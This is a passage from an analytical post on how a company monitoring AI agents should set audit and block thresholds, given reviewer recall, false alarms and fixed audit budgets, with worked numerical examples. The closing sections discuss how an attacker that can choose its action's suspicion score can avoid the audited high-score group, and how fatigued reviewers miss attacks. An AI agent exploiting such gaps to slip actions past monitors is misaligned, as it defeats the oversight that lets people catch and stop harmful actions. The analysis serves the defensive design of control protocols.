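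This model also assumes that every audited attack is caught, and with low recall the warnings would deter less. If an attacker gains 1 when missed and loses 4 when caught, and recall is perfect, auditing 20% of warned employees is just enough to make the attacker withdraw. A budget that covers 10% of alerts would then let the hospital warn half of the employees who trigger them. At a recall of 0.5, the hospital would have to audit 40% of those it warned, so the same budget would support warnings for only a quarter of the employees who trigger alerts.

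The threshold can also change over time. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) considers an attacker who knows the detector's threshold and chooses when to attack a system such as a water network. The attack does damage until the detector raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches the attack sooner but causes more false alarms, each of which somebody has to investigate. In the paper's simulations, a threshold that fell during critical periods and rose at other times led to lower losses than a fixed one.

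In this model, an alarm always ends the attack. If reviewers instead recognise a genuine alarm only with probability r, and the detector keeps raising new alarms at the same interval, the attack lasts about 1/r times as long. Shortening the interval between alarms then prevents more damage, so the threshold should fall as recall falls. The price rule gives the opposite result, even though nobody is deterred in either case, because it assumes that a missed attack does a fixed amount of damage and gets only one audit. Here the damage continues, and each new alarm is another chance to stop it. More alarms don't help if reviewers can't recognise the attack at all.

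### Allow, audit or block

So far, an action that nobody audits goes ahead. If the company can hold actions before they take effect, it can also block the most suspicious ones without an audit. (Offline monitoring comes too late for this, though undoing a change or suspending an agent is a rough equivalent.) Let V now stand for what the company loses by blocking a harmless action, and assume for the moment that audits raise no false alarms. The expected costs are

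- allow: p × L
- audit: c + (1 − r) × p × L
- block: (1 − p) × V

Auditing is cheaper than allowing when p is above c/(rL), as before. It is cheaper than blocking when

p < (V − c) / (V + (1 − r) × L)

As recall falls, the lower limit rises and the upper limit falls, so the range in which audits are worthwhile shrinks. The limits meet at the minimum useful recall, r = c/V + c/L. Below that recall, the company should allow or block each action based on its score, without an audit.

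Suppose a missed attack costs 1,000, blocking a harmless action costs 20 and an audit costs 1. The last column adds a reviewer who objects to 5% of harmless actions, which the company then blocks.

| Recall | Audit if the probability of attack is between | Same, with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% and 95% | 0.2% and 95% |
| 0.9 | 0.11% and 16% | 0.22% and 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% and 3.7% | 0.4% and 3.5% |
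| 0.2 | 0.5% and 2.3% | 1.0% and 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% and 2.1% | Never |
| 0.05 | Never | Never |

The upper limit falls quickly as recall falls, so blocking a very suspicious action without review can be better than auditing it, even with a good reviewer. An action with a 50% chance of being an attack is well worth auditing if reviewers never miss. At a recall of 0.9, a reviewer would let an attack through 5% of the time, for an expected loss of 50, while blocking the action has an expected loss of only 10.

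In this example, audits are worthwhile only if reviewers catch at least 5.1% of attacks. The testers who approved Claude Code's commands caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones. If auditors did no better, audits would be worthwhile only for actions with a 0.7% to 2.1% chance of being an attack. After 50 or more prompts, testers caught about 5%, just below the minimum. The costs are invented and approving prompts is a different job from auditing, so this doesn't show that auditors are useless late in the day. But it suggests that reviewers can get so tired that a company would do better to rely on the monitor's score alone.

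### How false alarms change the limits

Let f be the probability that a reviewer objects to a harmless action, and suppose the company blocks whatever the reviewer objects to. An audit then costs an extra f × (1 − p) × V, and it is worthwhile when p lies between

(c + fV) / (rL + fV) and ((1 − f)V − c) / ((1 − f)V + (1 − r)L)

With a false-alarm rate of f, the minimum useful recall becomes f + c/V + c/L, so each percentage point of false alarms requires another percentage point of recall. A reviewer who objects to everything falls short, because f is then 1 and the minimum exceeds 1. With 5% false alarms, the minimum in the example rises from 0.051 to 0.101.

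False alarms do much less harm if an objection leads to a follow-up review instead of an immediate block. Suppose a follow-up review costs four times as much as an audit and always clears harmless actions. At a recall of 0.5, false alarms then raise the lower limit from 0.2% to about 0.24%, compared with 0.4% when the company blocks immediately.

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when to order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the "testing" threshold, and treats without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. A test is useful only between the two, where its result could change what the doctor does.

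Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, objects that such models treat a test's accuracy as fixed. Many tests give a number rather than a yes or no, so doctors can choose how high a result must be to count as positive, and the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Models that ignore this recommend too little testing.

The objection applies to audits too, since reviewers can be more or less ready to flag an action. Suppose a reviewer who catches 50% of attacks with 5% false alarms could catch 87% by accepting 30% false alarms. With the same costs as before, audits at the 5% false alarm rate are worthwhile when the probability of attack is between 0.4% and 3.5%. The 30% rate is better when that probability is above about 1.3%, and it raises the upper limit to 9%. Giving reviewers the monitor's suspicion score and asking them to flag actions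 more readily when it is high could therefore make more audits worthwhile. However, reviewers might start to repeat the monitor's opinion instead of forming their own.

### Blocking with a fixed number of audits

The option to block also changes this section's first result, that the threshold stays the same when the number of audits is fixed. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) studies a fixed review budget with two thresholds, where people review the cases that fall between them. If reviewers are perfect and all errors are equally bad, reviewers should take the cases closest to a 50% probability, where the software is least certain. When a missed attack is far worse than a needless block, the probability at which allowing and blocking do equal expected harm is much lower, about 2% with the harm values used here.

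Suppose reviewers have time for 100 audits, and the queue contains 100 actions with a 10% chance of being an attack and 100 with a 1% chance. With perfect recall, auditing a 10% action saves 18 compared with blocking it, and auditing a 1% action saves 10 compared with allowing it. These figures exclude the cost of the audit because the company has already paid for the reviewers' hours. All 100 audits should therefore go to the 10% actions.

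At a recall of 0.5, auditing a 10% action leaves an expected loss of 50, compared with 18 for blocking it. The company should therefore block all the 10% actions and audit the 1% actions, where each audit still saves 5. The lower threshold falls even though the number of audits stays the same.

This holds only if blocking is an acceptable remedy. On average, 90 of the 100 blocked actions would be harmless, and the people waiting for that work might soon demand an exception.

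The same pattern appears in Yu and colleagues' main example, about days when a river may be too warm for salmon. They count a missed warm day as 100 times as bad as having to do one review, and a false alarm as three times as bad. With a perfect reviewer, a day that the classifier labels safe is worth reviewing if the chance of an error is above 1%, and a day it labels warm is worth reviewing if that chance is above 33%. By their formula, the first threshold rises to about 1.4% if the reviewer is right 90% of the time. For days labelled warm, review stops being worthwhile unless the reviewer is right more than 99% of the time, because wrongly overruling a warning means missing a warm day.

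Yu and colleagues show that if the aim is simply to make more correct decisions, reviewers help only if they are more accurate than the classifier on the cases they receive. In one test, the formula gave a break-even accuracy of 93%, and the experiment found it to be between 90% and 95%. They also tried a safeguard that sends cases with unfamiliar data to a person. At ten other river stations, it sent every case for review. This was the cheapest policy at eight of them, but only if reviewers were perfect and had unlimited time. A company monitoring a new kind of agent therefore can't assume that sending everything to tired reviewers is the safe choice.

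### When recall depends on the suspicion score

Reviewers probably recognise high-scoring attacks more often than low-scoring ones, because a blatant attack is likely both to get a high score from the monitor and to be easy for a person to recognise. If so, the threshold should be set using recall for attacks near it rather than average recall, because a small change in the threshold affects only the actions just above or below it. Suppose reviewers recognise 60% of the attacks they audit on average, but only 20% of those near the threshold. If a missed attack costs 1,000 times as much as an audit, using the average gives a threshold of 0.17%, while the correct one is 0.5%.

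Recall can also be lower for the highest-scoring actions, because a monitor may give a high score based on a subtle pattern across thousands of actions that a person reading one of them can't see. With a fixed number of equal-length audits, reviewers should then rank actions by p × r rather than by p. In the running example, each action in the top 100 is three times as likely to be the attack as one in the next 100. If recall were 15% in the top group and 50% in the next, spending 100 audits on the top group would catch 9% of all attacks, while spending them on the next group would catch 10%.

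Leaving the most suspicious actions unread for that reason would be strange. Blocking them, or sending them to a specialist who can see what the monitor detected, seems more sensible than wasting ordinary audits on them.

If an attacker can choose an action's score, the advice about low-scoring actions reverses. Suppose reviewers can make 100 audits of equal length in a queue of 400 actions, and recognise 60% of the attacks they audit anywhere in the queue. Auditing a random quarter of the queue guarantees catching 15% of attacks. If recall falls to 20% outside the 100 highest-scoring actions, the best guarantee comes from moving audits to where recall is worse, as in the two-type example. Ten audits then go to the top 100 actions and 90 to the other 300.

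That plan catches only 6% of attacks, wherever they are. Auditing just the 100 highest-scoring actions would catch 36% if the attack were where the monitor's scores indicate, but none if the attacker avoided that group. Moving the threshold can't raise the guaranteed catch rate much, but raising recall on low-scoring attacks to 40% would lift it to about 11%.
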